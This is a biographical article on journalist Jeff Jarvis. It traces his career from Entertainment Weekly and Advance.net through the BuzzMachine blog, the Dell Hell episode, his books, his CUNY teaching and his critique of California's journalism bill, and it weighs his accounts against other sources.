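# Jeff Jarvis: from magazine editor to journalism professor and AI commentator

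## Newspapers, Entertainment Weekly and the first news websites, 1972 to 2005

Jeff Jarvis (born 1954) is an American journalist, author and journalism teacher. He created the magazine Entertainment Weekly, ran the online arm of Advance Publications, a family-owned newspaper and magazine group, and taught at the City University of New York's journalism school from its founding. People who follow the debate about AI usually know him as an opponent of the claim that AI may destroy humanity. He cohosts two podcasts on AI, *Intelligent Machines* and *AI Inside*, and edits a book series on AI and the humanities. Much of what he says about AI starts from a theory he formed in jobs he held between 1972 and 2005, about how mass media made money and why that stopped working.

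Most of the detail about those jobs comes from Jarvis's own later accounts. He gave one long account to Martin Nisenholtz, formerly of the New York Times, in Riptide's *Jeff Jarvis*, a 2013 interview for an oral history of digital journalism. He gave another to Sean Plottner in *The Whistleblower*, more than thirty years after *Entertainment Weekly* launched. Reporting from the time confirms the outline but is hard to reconcile with his version in a few places.

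### From a suburban weekly to People

In 1972 Jarvis was the only journalist at the Addison Herald-Register, a suburban weekly. He worked at papers in Iowa and Detroit, then at Chicago Today and the Chicago Tribune, which hired him in 1974 while he was still an undergraduate. He later wrote a column for the San Francisco Examiner, then took a job in New York at People, a celebrity weekly published by Time Inc.

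Staff at Time Inc. told Jarvis that newspaper people did not succeed there. During his tryout week, he wrote a hundred-line story in an hour or two and asked for the next one. At his first staff meeting, the editor, Pat Ryan, begged her writers to try to finish one story a week. Jarvis became the magazine's television critic more or less by accident, when a colleague warned Ryan that Jarvis would leave for California unless she gave him the post. He thought a critic should watch on the audience's behalf, as a fan who gets angry when the medium fails. He has since rejected part of this idea, telling Plottner that it was one of the absurdities of mass media for one person to decide what everyone should watch.

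### Entertainment Weekly

Jarvis says *Entertainment Weekly* began with a *People* cover that sold badly. A hit series on the cover normally sold the issue, but one week it didn't, and Ryan shouted down the corridor at him that TV was dead. Cable, video recorders and compact discs had given audiences far more to choose from, and *People* was moving away from stars' work towards their births, illnesses and affairs. Jarvis saw room for a magazine that reviewed the work. In a 1984 memo, which The Fine Print's *The Influential Rise and Fated Fall of Entertainment Weekly* quotes, he complained that there was "simply too much to choose from" and proposed to sell the magazine to baby boomers and yuppies. Henry Grunwald, editor-in-chief of all Time Inc.'s magazines, rejected the proposal on the grounds, according to Jarvis, that people who watch television don't read.

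Jarvis remembers the proposal gathering dust for six years. Mediaite's *Jeff Jarvis' Revealing And Hand Typed Entertainment Weekly Pitch From 1988* describes an eight-page pitch in which Jarvis argued that the moment had come, since half of Americans now had cable and 65 percent had video recorders. The proposal was therefore revived after about four years, and the magazine launched after six. By then Michael Klingensmith, a Time Inc. business executive, had come up with much the same idea. Anne Helen Petersen's 2014 history, *The Trials of 'Entertainment Weekly'*, is the best independent check on Jarvis's story, and it says the two men proposed the magazine independently.

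Jarvis made prototypes, which the company tested by post. In this method, called "dry testing", a publisher sends out subscription offers for a magazine that does not yet exist and counts the replies to estimate demand and the cost of winning each subscriber. Klingensmith had been doing this for more than a year by July 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Weekly Will Focus on Entertainment*. Time Inc. had reason to be cautious because it had lost about $47 million on TV-Cable Week, a listings guide that lasted five months in 1983. Jarvis says that management appointed a task force to kill the new idea, and that it produced every argument against it. Jason McManus, who had succeeded Grunwald and wanted a launch of his own, went ahead with the magazine.

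The company announced the magazine in July 1989, the same day its lawyers were in a Delaware court defending its merger with Warner Communications against a hostile bid from Paramount. It planned a starting circulation of 500,000, with more than 80 percent of copies going to subscribers at $1 each and the rest selling for $1.95. Time's *News That You Can Choose* put the cost of the launch at $30 million after taxes and reported that the publishers hoped for a profit in four years. The magazine would grade films, television, books, music and videos from A to F and, in McManus's words, deal with "products, not personalities".

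The first issue of Entertainment Weekly appeared in February 1990 with the singer k.d. lang on the cover. Demand looked excellent. Time Inc. had bound a twelve-page sample into its other magazines, and Petersen counts 790,000 requests for subscriptions and sample copies before publication.

Many of those readers had answered an offer of "four free issues". They got four copies and then an invoice for a year's subscription with the four deducted. They could cancel without paying anything, and a large number did. Jarvis blames a mistake about the audience. Research had predicted professionals in their mid-thirties, he says, but the magazine drew teenagers and people in their twenties, who took the free copies and couldn't afford to subscribe. Petersen, however, gives a median reader age of 36.7, close to what the company wanted. Both may be right, because her figure seems to describe people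 who signed up before launch, while Jarvis is talking about those who wouldn't pay afterwards. He gives no figure to support his account.

Newsstand sales went badly too. Jarvis says he had designed a magazine for subscribers and that nobody told him the circulation director had bought display racks at Kmart, Caldor and other big chains. The director complained that an early cover on Tim O'Brien's Vietnam book *The Things They Carried* was camouflaged on the shelf. Many copies came back unsold. The 1989 plan did allow for some newsstand sales, so what surprised Jarvis must have been the number of copies sent to newsstands.

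Advertisers told reporters that the design made their advertisements hard to notice. Critics in the trade soon complained about the content too, calling the magazine snooty. In March it gave *Pretty Woman* a D. Petersen reports that the bosses were livid because they thought it irresponsible to ignore how much people liked the film, which was Disney's, so they were not protecting a Warner product. One senior editor calculated a grade-point average for the reviews to show Jarvis that he was too mean to entertainment. Meanwhile, the newly merged Time Warner reported a quarterly loss of $187 million. A redesigned issue with bolder type and Tom Cruise on the cover reached newsstands on 25 May.

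### "Creative differences"

Jarvis left within three weeks. The New York Times reported his resignation on 12 June 1990, and a spokesman, Peter Castiglio, attributed it to "creative differences" with senior management. Time's *Reworking The First Act* attributed the same phrase to Jarvis himself, though Time was not a neutral source because it belonged to the company he was leaving.

He later gave Plottner a harsher account. He said he thought management was harassing him because it wanted him out, and that one Friday he threw a copy of the magazine on the floor in front of a senior editor, said he didn't have to take this, and left. (If he has the weekday right, that was 8 June; the 12 June date in some biographies appears to be the date of the newspaper report.) He had also refused to sign the managing editor's contract because it contained a non-denigration clause, and he thought it wrong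 for a journalist to promise not to disparage the company. He says he would have collected three years' salary, bonus and benefits if he had signed and waited for the company to fire him. He kept his documents and drew on them for his book *Magazine* (2023).

According to Petersen, Jarvis said he had built a subscription magazine for educated, upper-middle-class readers, while Time Warner wanted a middlebrow one that sold on newsstands. That is a creative difference, so the two versions are closer than they sound. The harassment claim rests on Jarvis's word alone.

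James Seymore, a senior editor at People, took over Entertainment Weekly. He ran more celebrity features and moved the reviews to the back, where they could stay harsh without setting the tone of the whole magazine. Jarvis thinks it ended up in good hands. According to *Jeff Jarvis on the Birth of a Magazine*, student Erica Soto's report of a class he later taught, the company spent $200 million on the magazine before breaking even.

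Sources disagree about who founded Entertainment Weekly. A Latino Media Summit biography gives Jarvis's exact title, "creator and founding managing editor". At Time Inc., the managing editor was the top editor of a magazine, since the whole company had only one editor-in-chief. Frontline's *Jeff Jarvis* shortens the title to "founder". Klingensmith also has a fair claim to be called the founder, having proposed the idea separately and served as the first publisher. Some reference works call Jarvis the creator and Klingensmith the founder. Some accounts also name David Morris, but neither Time nor the Los Angeles Times mentioned him when reporting the launch plans.

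### Delphi and Advance

Jarvis joined the New York Daily News as Sunday editor and associate publisher. By March 1992, TV Guide had named him its first full-time critic, Chip Rowe noted in *Bylines* (1992). He had owned a computer since 1981, and at TV Guide he began reading Usenet, a network of online discussion groups where viewers wrote detailed guides to television episodes without pay. He has said this gave him his first sense of what people would do together online.

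Jarvis's first internet job lasted a month. Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation had just bought Delphi, an online service with at most 100,000 subscribers and a text-only menu, and hired him as head of content. He calls the job a disaster, and one of his employees called him the "bungee boss". Simson Garfinkel's *The Delphi Deal*, a 1994 report in Wired, is more favorable to Delphi. It describes the service as profitable and as the only major one that let subscribers create and run their own discussion groups. Jarvis would spend the next decade urging newspapers to do more or less the same. The report ends by predicting that content would be the main area of activity in the 1990s. News Corporation let Delphi's customer base dwindle and eventually sold the service back to some of its founders, according to Adweek's *A Prolonged History of Murdoch's iBlunders*.

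In 1994 Jarvis joined Advance, the Newhouse family's company, which owned local newspapers across the country and the Condé Nast magazines. The company was deciding whether to put its news on CompuServe, AOL or the new World Wide Web, and he was among those who argued for the web. His first site there, Rain or Shine, gave only a five-day weather forecast. He then helped start NJ.com, which carried news from Advance's New Jersey papers. He also helped start its sister sites in other states and became president of the online division, Advance.net.

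Jarvis gives most of the credit for the strategy to his boss, Steve Newhouse, who told Riptide (2013) that he had "elected" himself to look after new media because nobody else in the family business wanted to. Advance incorporated its online companies separately from the newspapers and gave them their own staff, partly because the family guaranteed lifetime employment at its non-union papers and did not want to extend that promise to a business that might vanish. Newhouse also feared that newspaper editors would copy the paper onto a screen and that their sales staff would throw in web advertising as a free extra. He wanted forums where readers could say what they liked, "smart and stupid" in Jarvis's phrase, which few newsrooms would have allowed under their own name. On NJ.com, people talked about their towns and their children's soccer and wrestling.

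Condé Nast resisted harder. Its food site, Epicurious, pooled recipes from the competing magazines Gourmet and Bon Appétit and added a forum, Gail's Recipe Swap. Users asked for a chat room, started their own projects and organised meetings in Chicago, and some got married. When advertising collapsed in the dot-com crash, Jarvis suggested charging for the recipes, but the market recovered before anyone did so.

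### What web advertising broke

At Advance, Jarvis also developed his account of the mass-media business model, which he has taught and repeated ever since. In his account, a publication sells every advertiser access to its whole audience, whether or not each reader sees the ad. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that the model dates to 1893, when the publisher Frank Munsey cut his magazine's price to a dime, lost money on each copy and made it back on advertising.

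An invented example shows why the web was so hard on it. A newspaper has 100,000 readers and 20 advertisers, each paying $20 per thousand readers. Each advertiser pays $2,000, so the paper takes in $40,000 a day, even if only 10,000 people turn to the page with the tyre dealer's advertisement. Every reader brings in 40 cents a day, including one who buys the paper for a single comic strip. Jarvis's own example is Beetle Bailey, which editors would drop and then, after a few angry calls, restore with an apology. If the paper moves to the web with the same readers and the same rate, the server counts only 10,000 deliveries of the tyre advertisement, and the dealer pays $200. If the other 19 advertisers are in the same position, the day's revenue is $4,000. A specialist site with 10,000 readers, all of whom see the tyre advertisement, can also charge the dealer $200.

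Jarvis watched the industry learn this on a committee of the Audit Bureau of Circulations, which certified how many copies publishers sold. Advertisers wanted a count of their own advertisements, but the committee spent hours defining a "page view" because it assumed they would want a certified total audience for each website.

The example slightly overstates the case for the theory, since a print advertiser who suspects that nine in ten readers skip the page will bargain for a lower rate. Jarvis has also been inconsistent about size. He told Plottner that scale no longer mattered, but in 2013 he told Riptide that Advance had needed scale before it could do anything online, and that the New York Times could not have charged readers without it. A large audience still helped, then, but a publisher could no longer charge every advertiser for all of it. Jarvis gives abundance as a second cause.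 Publishers could keep print prices up because space was scarce, but the web never runs out of pages, so the $20 rate would not have survived either. Nisenholtz mentioned hearing that Facebook was selling advertisements at nine cents per thousand, a price at which the tyre dealer would owe 90 cents.

New companies beat Condé Nast even in fields where it owned the best-known titles, such as weddings. Condé Nast published Brides and bought its rival Modern Bride, but lost the online market to The Knot, a start-up with no magazine. Jarvis gives two reasons. First, the readership replaces itself about every 18 months, so an established name means little to the next couples. Second, The Knot saw itself as a service that helped people get something done, as did TripAdvisor in travel and Allrecipes in cooking, while magazine companies saw themselves as makers of content and expected payment because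 they had worked hard on it. In his view, content still has value, but mostly as a tool that helps readers do something else.

This explains The Knot well, though Jarvis offered the explanation after the winners were known. Nisenholtz suggested instead that Condé Nast's sites lacked engineers and entrepreneurial leaders, and relied on cheap material from the print magazines. Jarvis agreed with much of that. A company that thought of itself as a service could still have failed if it lacked the people to build one.

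By the end he had doubts about the separate companies too. Separation had protected the websites from print editors, but it also let those editors treat the internet as someone else's responsibility. He says he nearly told Newhouse to fire him, close the division and make the print staff responsible for the digital future. Newhouse kept the division, and Jarvis left in 2005 to teach. By then he had been writing a blog, BuzzMachine, for four years.

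## BuzzMachine and the books on the open internet, from 2001

On 11 September 2001 Jarvis was on the last PATH train from New Jersey to arrive under the World Trade Center as the first plane hit. He made his way to midtown and wrote an account for Advance's newspapers. He had more memories than he could fit in the story, so he started a blog, BuzzMachine, which he expected to keep going for a few weeks.

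Jarvis already knew about blogs. Nick Denton, who later founded the gossip site Gawker, had once hooked up a laptop at a law firm to show him Blogger, a service that let people publish a web page by typing and pressing a button. Jarvis told Riptide that he couldn't see why the published page mattered, though he later got the Newhouses to invest in Blogger when it needed saving.

Jarvis changed his mind after two bloggers in Los Angeles, Ken Layne and Matt Welch, heard about his posts from Denton, wrote about them and linked to him. He wrote back and linked to the top of their site. Denton lectured him about the permalink, the fixed address of a single post, without which later readers land on something else. Jarvis realised that he and the two bloggers had held a conversation while writing in different places at different times. He concluded that the link had changed media from a product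 or a lecture into a conversation.

Advance's reader forums had also let people talk to each other, but on a site the company owned, while bloggers each kept their own site and linked to one another. This became Jarvis's model of the open internet, a network on which anyone can publish, link and reply without a gatekeeper's permission. He based this broad conclusion on one exchange, which had started with an introduction from a well-connected friend.

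At work, Jarvis tried to get other people to blog. At a meeting in New Jersey, he invited residents to blog about their towns on NJ.com. One of them, Debbie Galant, liked the idea but questioned why she should do it for him, and started her own local site, Baristanet. At Condé Nast, he taught the Vanity Fair writer James Wolcott to blog, though colleagues had to arrange the lesson quietly.

A blogger has no editor to ask about conflicts of interest, so Jarvis put up a page headed "About Me & Disclosures". Mary-Lou Ciampa, a journalism student writing for Zion's series *100 articles* (2011), described it as a list of every company he had dealt with, professionally or personally. On it he also called himself a liberal and "a centrist leaning left". The page is meant to let readers judge how far his interests influence what he writes. They had reason to want to, since he wrote about media companies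 and also consulted for them, including About.com, which the New York Times bought in 2005. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, though, and it only helps readers who visit the page.

### Dell Hell

In June 2005 Jarvis bought a Dell laptop and paid for four years of repairs at home. The laptop overheated and couldn't hold a network connection, and Dell failed to provide the home repairs. "The machine is a lemon and the service is a lie," he wrote on 21 June, in a post that CustomerThink quotes. His sign-off, according to *Dell's Hell* (2007), was "DELL SUCKS. DELL LIES. Put that in your Google and smoke it." He told Chief Marketer, in *Dell Takes One Hell of a Blogging*, that he wanted to join the "sucks index", the consumer reports that turn up when someone searches for a brand name followed by "sucks".

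Other Dell customers sent Jarvis similar stories. He linked to them and wrote more posts, including one headed "Dell Hell", and within two weeks he reported that his page ranked fifth in Google's results for "Dell sucks". Several well-known bloggers told Dell to look after him because he was influential. Steve Rubel, who worked in public relations, said he would have flown his best technician to the house of such an "A-lister".

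The technology writer Ed Bott was disgusted, and in *A is for Arrogant, B is for Bloggers, D is for Dell* (2005) he pointed out that he had been writing about failing Dell power supplies since November 2004 and that a site called Dell Hell already came first in a Google search for that phrase. He argued that sending a technician to Jarvis would fix one laptop without helping millions of other customers. Bott didn't accuse Jarvis of asking for favours, and said that Jarvis agreed with him. But Jarvis also wrote that year, in a passage reprinted in Saylor Academy's *online reputation management*, that if Dell were really smart "they'd hire me (yes, me)" to teach it about blogs.

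*Managing Corporate Reputation in the Blogosphere* (Del Vecchio et al., 2011), the most detailed study of the affair, traces the trouble to 2001, when Dell moved product support to India and cut the number of technicians who made house calls, but kept selling plans that promised home visits. A Dell representative initially described the company's policy on blogs as "look, don't touch". In July 2005 Dell closed its customer service forum, though according to *Jeff Jarvis Delighted With Dell (Wait…What?!?!)* it closed only part of it.

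Later that summer Jarvis published an open letter to Dell's head of marketing and its founder and chairman, Michael Dell. MediaPost's *Jeff Jarvis vs. Dell* reported that BuzzMachine had a little over 5,000 visitors on many days, yet the letter became the third most linked-to post on any blog. The company refunded his money, and its public relations staff phoned him in late August. On 26 August he got another call that sounded like customer service but turned out to be a sales pitch for broadband. By then Dell's public relations staff had begun passing online complaints to customer service when they could identify the writer.

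A year later, in the summer of 2006, Dell announced it would spend more than $100 million on customer service and started a blog whose early posts mentioned Jarvis by name. It then opened IdeaStorm, a site where customers proposed and voted on product ideas. *Blogs changing Dell* (2007) quotes Jarvis describing the team Dell set up to contact unhappy bloggers. In October 2007 he wrote in BusinessWeek that Dell had gone "from worst to first".

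Popular versions of the story also cite Dell's share price, which fell from over $40 to under $20 in the year after the first post. But Dell had other problems. Rivals had copied its methods and matched its costs. In August 2006 Knowledge at Wharton cited a Wall Street Journal report that Dell had neglected the consumer market while demand moved to laptops, and that quarterly earnings were down 51 percent. The Journal also listed poor service, but that can lose customers whether or not anyone blogs about it. A white paper on Jarvis's influence, described in ClickZ's *Blogs and Dell's Enduring Hell*, called the effect of the negative links inconclusive.

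Del Vecchio and colleagues counted 210 blog posts containing "Dell Hell" in the third quarter of 2005 and 511 in the second quarter of 2007, after Dell's spending. The share that were negative fell from 44 to 29 percent, but their number rose from about 92 to about 148. Bloggers were still using the phrase in 2007, though blogging was growing fast, which could account for the whole increase.

Dell certainly noticed Jarvis and changed how it dealt with bloggers, but the evidence that it fixed its service is weaker. In *Next Business Day* (2009), a customer complained that "next business day" repairs still took days, weeks or months, and that Dell had been told to blog when it needed to stop making promises it couldn't keep. The post went up at five in the morning, monitoring software picked it up at nine, and at ten a technician phoned to say he would be there by one. Bott had warned about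 this in 2005.

### What Would Google Do?

Jarvis opened his first book on the internet, *What Would Google Do?* (2009), with the Dell story. He argues that companies and public institutions should copy the methods that made Google successful, such as giving customers control, linking to what others do better, and building platforms on which other people can do business. In the second half he applies these methods to one industry after another. He imagines, for example, an airline that lets the passengers on a flight talk to each other online to swap advice about the destination or share a taxi.

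He explained the business side most clearly to Riptide, using the example of searches for "Paris". If 1,000 people a day search for the word, a magazine company would treat them as a scarce audience and charge hotels whatever the market would bear to reach them. Google charges a hotel only when somebody clicks. With 20 clicks at a hypothetical 50 cents each, Google earns $10 and the hotel pays nothing for the other 980 people. To earn more, Google looks for other pages about Paris where the ad would be useful, including the New York Times travel pages. In Jarvis's view, Google offered the newspapers' advertisers a better deal, by taking on their risk and profiting from abundance, rather than stealing them.

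This account explains well why the mass-media business model lost, but it omits that Google also profits from scarcity, because it auctions its advertising positions and only one advertisement can be at the top of the page. Even Denton disagreed with Jarvis about abundance, and Jarvis conceded to Riptide that a publisher such as the Times could still hold its prices up, if precariously. The airline example is harder to defend. Passengers might enjoy the conversation, but an airline still has to buy aircraft and fuel for a fixed number of seats, while an extra web page costs Google almost nothing.

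Jarvis summed up his advice to newspapers as "Do what you do best and link to the rest." By that rule, a Cincinnati paper would cover Cincinnati and link to the Times for news from Washington.

In Slate in November 2008, two months before the book came out, Ron Rosenbaum questioned Jarvis's standing as a web guru and accused him of gloating over the death of print while reporters were losing their jobs. Jarvis had written that autumn that the fall of journalism was journalists' own fault, because they had failed to foresee the change and prepare for it. He had seen print editors at Advance leave the internet to others. He later volunteered to Riptide that he too had been wrong about blogs, Facebook's News Feed and the Times running Google's advertisements.

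Those admissions count against the charge that Jarvis's tone was gloating, but Rosenbaum's complaint about blaming reporters is a good objection to his argument. If the web broke the mass-media business model the way Jarvis says, most of the advertising money was going to leave whatever reporters did. Owners and editors could have prepared better, but city-desk reporters had little say.

### Public Parts

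*Public Parts* (2011) defends what Jarvis calls publicness, the habit of sharing information openly. He accepts that privacy needs protection but thinks it already has plenty of advocates, while few people speak up for the benefits of sharing. He defines privacy as an ethic of knowing, which governs what people do with what they learn about someone else, and publicness as an ethic of sharing what might help others.

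Jarvis's best example comes from Germany, where in 2010 Google, under pressure from officials, let residents have their homes blurred in Street View, its collection of street-level photographs. About 244,000 households asked for this. Jarvis thought it set a bad precedent. He argued that anyone can see the front of a house from a public street, and that once people can have a public view removed from the record, officials and companies will want the same right against citizens and journalists with cameras. He also teased Germans for wanting to hide the fronts of their houses while sitting naked with strangers in mixed-sex saunas.

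This reflects Jarvis's preference for rules on how people use information over rules on who may collect it. For example, if an employee has a serious illness, a rule on collection would try to stop the employer from finding out, while a rule on use would let the information circulate but forbid the employer to sack anyone because of it. Rules on use leave patients free to share their experiences in public, which Jarvis values. But enforcing them depends on proving why someone lost a job, and employers seldom write that down. They also cannot make information private again once it has spread.

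The sauna joke has a similar weakness. Bathers know who can see them and nobody keeps a searchable copy, so people can reasonably accept that kind of exposure and refuse the other.

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, reviewed the book at length in The New Republic under the title "The Internet Intellectual". He wrote that it should have stayed a tweet, and he found its scholarship thin, particularly on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of how a public sphere of debate arose. The complaint about scholarship matters more than the insult, because Jarvis bases a general theory of publicness on that history. Still, a mistake about Habermas wouldn't settle whether Germany should have let people blur their houses, and the review doesn't refute Jarvis's worry about photographers' rights.

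Rurik Bradbury mocked Jarvis on Twitter as @ProfJeffJarvis, a parody of a professor who talks in technology slogans, which gathered more than 30,000 followers. Bradbury said he picked Jarvis as a man with "online influence massively greater than the thoughtfulness of his positions". Jarvis called him "my minor tormentor, my idiot imposter, my personal troll" and complained to a Twitter executive, but took it no further. The parody is almost entirely about Jarvis's style. Slogans like "Do what you do best and link to the rest" are easy to parody, but that one is also usable advice for a newspaper with a shrinking staff.

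### Twitter and the #BrokenTimes

By then Jarvis, a defender of the open internet, was doing much of his own writing on Twitter. In 2013 he had praised it to Riptide as a more productive way to deal with an audience, but he has since told Plottner that he regrets the move. He controls BuzzMachine, which runs on open-source WordPress software, but years of his public conversation had taken place on Twitter, a private company that Elon Musk could buy.

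Jarvis now blogs less often, saving it for longer pieces that he publishes on both Medium and BuzzMachine. Some are about AI. He shares short daily posts on six social networks at once, including Bluesky and Twitter, which he refuses to call X. Many carry the hashtag #BrokenTimes.

Jarvis's quarrel with the New York Times goes back to the early years of blogging, when he urged its editor, Bill Keller, to invite bloggers in for bagels and Keller mocked him for presuming to speak for them all. Jarvis now believes that the United States is going through a fascist coup and that the Times won't use the word. He explains this with his theory of mass media. The paper used to get most of its revenue from advertising and now gets most of it from readers, most of whom are liberal. He thinks it annoys those readers on purpose, to prove that they don't own it and that it still speaks to the whole country,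 and that it is losing them as a result. That loss is doubtful, since the paper's subscriber total was still growing in 2025, though games and recipes account for some of those subscriptions.

*A day in the life of the #BrokenTimes* (Jarvis, 2026) reviews the Times's coverage on a single day, 30 October, just before the midterm elections. Jarvis objects to a long profile of Tom Kean Jr., the Republican congressman in Jarvis's own New Jersey district, which the paper ran without getting an interview and which left Kean's Democratic opponent until the very end. He also objects to the word "unusual" for Justice Department activity that he calls election interference. The Kean example is specific enough to check, but Jarvis chose the articles himself, all from one day, and he votes in that district, so his list can't show that the paper as a whole leans one way.

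Many liberals share his view. Kennedy (2026), in *A perceptive analysis of why The New York Times struggles*, calls the paper's failings an obsession on the left and says he has often been one of the critics. There is also some evidence against this view. The Times editorial board publishes an "Autocracy Index", which scores 12 markers of democratic erosion out of ten. Froomkin (2026), in *New York Times editors don't get how close we are to autocracy*, thinks the average score of 4 is absurdly low, but he calls the board's summary of Trump's efforts to stay in power excellent. The opinion pages, at least, use the word "autocracy", while Jarvis's examples come mostly from the news coverage. He told Plottner that people often ask why he doesn't cancel his subscription, and that he has no intention of doing so.

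## Teaching at CUNY, later university posts and books on print, 2005 to 2026

In September 2005 the City University of New York (CUNY) named Jarvis an associate professor and director of new media at its graduate journalism school, which had not yet opened. The New York Times joked that old-school journalists might want to "avert their eyes", as quoted by the blogger Soltan (2005). Jarvis had been working on the curriculum since 2004 for Stephen Shepard, the founding dean and a former editor of BusinessWeek, who planned to require every student to take at least one class in digital journalism.

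In his farewell post, *Moving on*, Jarvis (2023) recalled that he was the first professor the school hired. He had only a bachelor's degree and calls himself "a fake academic". He resigned on his first day. At a meeting he had suggested that the faculty needed to learn digital tools, and several people objected to being told what to learn. He brooded on it, then emailed Shepard and the associate dean, Judith Watson, to say they had all made a mistake. Shepard replied that the people who objected were on a temporary curriculum committee, not the faculty. Over lunch, he and Watson told Jarvis he could teach a course on entrepreneurial journalism that the committee had killed, and he stayed for 18 years. When Columbia Journalism Review asked Shepard in 2013 what it was like to be Jarvis's boss, he said Jarvis could be "high-maintenance at times" but was a stimulating and creative colleague.

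### Three programmes and a center

The rejected course grew into a certificate and then a master's degree in entrepreneurial journalism, which taught journalists to start and run news businesses. Jarvis says both were the first in the country. Students worked on their own ventures, some with grants, and Jarvis taught them why the mass-media business model had stopped working. The programme has since moved online and now serves independent journalists.

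Jarvis is proudest of the second degree, in engagement journalism, which starts with listening to a community to learn what it needs. He told Plottner that reporters usually arrive with a story in mind and collect quotes to fill the gaps. His students had to put down the notebook and camera, listen, and check with people that they had understood correctly before asking whether journalism could help. When an editor turns down a student's idea about a smaller community as "not big enough", he blames the mass-media business model.

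Listening first is a good remedy for that, but Jarvis says less about its drawbacks. A reporter who sets out to serve a community may find it harder to publish what its members would rather not read, and somebody still has to decide who speaks for the community.

The degree, originally in "social journalism", began with a conversation in California in 2014. Shepard's successor, Sarah Bartlett, had read Jarvis's writing on the subject and asked whether the school taught it. They sketched a curriculum on napkins, and by the end of the week they had money from Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn. The Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, matched Hoffman's contribution, according to Newmark J-School's *Dr. Carrie Brown to Lead Proposed New Social Journalism Degree Program*. Jarvis remembers having students in class that autumn, but the announcement gave January as the planned start,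 and Newmark J-School (2021) dated the launch to 2015. The school changed the degree's name in 2021 because social media was never the essence of the program.

The third programme, News Innovation and Leadership, trains people who already manage newsrooms. Jarvis wanted it so that they would not be "corrupted getting MBAs". He counts it as a third master's degree, though the biography in a paper he wrote in 2024 lists two degrees and "an executive program".

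Leonard Tow, whose family foundation supports journalism, offered a $3 million challenge grant for a center that would study how news could pay for itself. The Knight Foundation matched the grant, as *New York university to create entrepreneurial journalism centre* reported, and the Tow-Knight Center for Entrepreneurial Journalism opened in 2010 with Jarvis as director. The Tow foundation later endowed a professorship for him.

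The center researched business models and helped start-ups, including the magazine Narratively and the coding school Skillcrush. Jarvis complained to Poynter in 2016 that many journalism schools took three years to approve a new course, while CUNY had settled its social journalism degree in less than a year. Knight gave another $3.5 million that year. The center organized "communities of practice", groups of people doing new kinds of newsroom jobs, and two of these became independent organizations.

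### Money from Facebook and Google

In April 2017, after the 2016 American election had left many people worried about false news, nine funders, including Facebook, the Ford and Knight foundations and Craigslist founder Craig Newmark, put $14 million into the News Integrity Initiative, a project to improve news literacy and trust in journalism. The school ran it through Jarvis's center. To keep some distance, the project's manager reported to the dean, according to Newmark J-School's *Announcing the News Integrity Initiative to Increase Trust in Journalism* (2017). Columbia Journalism Review's *The platform patrons* (2018) listed the $14 million among Facebook's spending on journalism, although that total included the other funders' contributions.

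Jarvis told the magazine he had hesitated to take the money. He was known for his opinions about media and technology companies and expected people to judge him, but he decided the work was worth it. Siva Vaidhyanathan, a media scholar at the University of Virginia, thought such deals were bad for journalism regardless of what the money paid for. Google and Facebook compete with publishers for advertising, and he said journalistic institutions were "feeding the beasts that are starving them". Vaidhyanathan later led a gathering of internet researchers at Jarvis's center, so the center evidently still hosted Facebook's critics after taking the company's money.

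Google also supported the center, through its head of news, Richard Gingras, whom Jarvis calls a friend. In his farewell, Jarvis said he "had a hand" in about $53 million of support in total, but gave no breakdown. The center's founding grants, Knight's 2016 grant and the News Integrity Initiative add up to $23.5 million, so the $53 million probably also includes Newmark's endowment of the school, which took Newmark's name in 2018. Jarvis added that no technology company had ever paid him.

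That statement covers his own income, but a professor can also benefit when a company pays for his center. Jarvis has set a stricter standard for others. In an online discussion with Columbia Journalism Review, he argued that government money puts journalists at risk of a "mortal conflict of interest" and advised people to follow the money, though he conceded that any source of revenue can create a conflict.

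While he directed the center, Jarvis campaigned against a federal bill that would have let publishers bargain jointly with Google and Facebook for payment. "Handouts are not a business model," he wrote on Twitter, as quoted by E&P Reports. He had held this view long before either company gave the school anything. In *What Would Google Do?* (2009), he was already telling newspapers that links helped them, so the companies' money probably didn't change his mind. It may have given a bigger platform to someone who already agreed with them, which would be harder to detect than a change of mind and harder for him to rule out.

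### The California bill

In April 2024, Jarvis (2024) published *The California Journalism Preservation Act*, an analysis of the state bill of that name. The bill would have made the largest platforms, in practice Google and Meta, pay publishers a "journalism usage fee". An arbitrator would have set the amount, and each publisher's share would have depended on how often links to its articles appeared on pages served to Californians.

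Jarvis's main objection is that the bill accounted for the value of news to platforms but not the value of links to publishers. He cites Germany, where the publisher Axel Springer refused to let Google show extracts from its articles for free. Springer's traffic from Google search fell by 40 percent and from Google News by 80 percent, and it gave in after two weeks. In Spain, Google closed Google News rather than pay, and daily visits to news sites dropped by 8.4 to 14.6 percent.

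These figures show that links are valuable to publishers, but not that news is worth nothing to Google. The German case also supports the other side, because if one of Europe's largest publishers could hold out for only two weeks, smaller ones have little hope of a fair negotiation without a law to support them.

Jarvis is more persuasive on who would have received the money. Paying by the link rewards volume. A site that rewrote ten celebrity stories could earn ten times as much as one that spent the same week on a single investigation, if each article appeared equally often. Outlets earning under $100,000 a year got nothing, which in 2021 would have excluded 44 percent of the members of LION, an association of independent local news sites. El Tímpano, an Oakland service that reaches people by text message, would have earned nothing for that work, although it is close to what Jarvis means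 by engagement journalism. Meanwhile hedge funds or private equity firms controlled 18 of the state's 25 largest newspapers. (He discloses that until 2015 he advised Digital First Media, a chain with a hedge fund behind it.)

The California Foundation for Commerce and Education, an affiliate of the state's Chamber of Commerce, commissioned the paper and paid Jarvis for it. He discloses this on the last of the paper's 41 pages, and much earlier in the version he published with Nieman Lab (2024). In that version, he also reports that he asked the foundation's president, Loren Kaye, why it wanted the paper, and Kaye answered that access to news was "of deep interest to California businesses". Jarvis says the Chamber had no influence on what he wrote.

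Matt Pearce, whose union represented journalists and supported the bill, wrote in *Big Tech is behind those creepy "oppose AB 886" ads in California* that the Chamber was paying for Jarvis "to fly in and lobby". He included the Chamber among opponents that had Google as a major funder or member, but didn't say how much Google gave it. If Pearce is right about the membership, it can be true both that no technology company paid Jarvis and that he took a fee from a group that one of them helps to fund.

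Pearce also answered some of the objections. By the time he wrote, platforms could pay a fixed sum instead of going to arbitration, which dealt with Jarvis's complaint that the bill set no limit. Publishers with more than five employees would have to spend at least 70 percent of the money on payroll. Jarvis had already objected to that kind of rule, arguing that an owner can put the new money into salaries and take the same amount of old money out.

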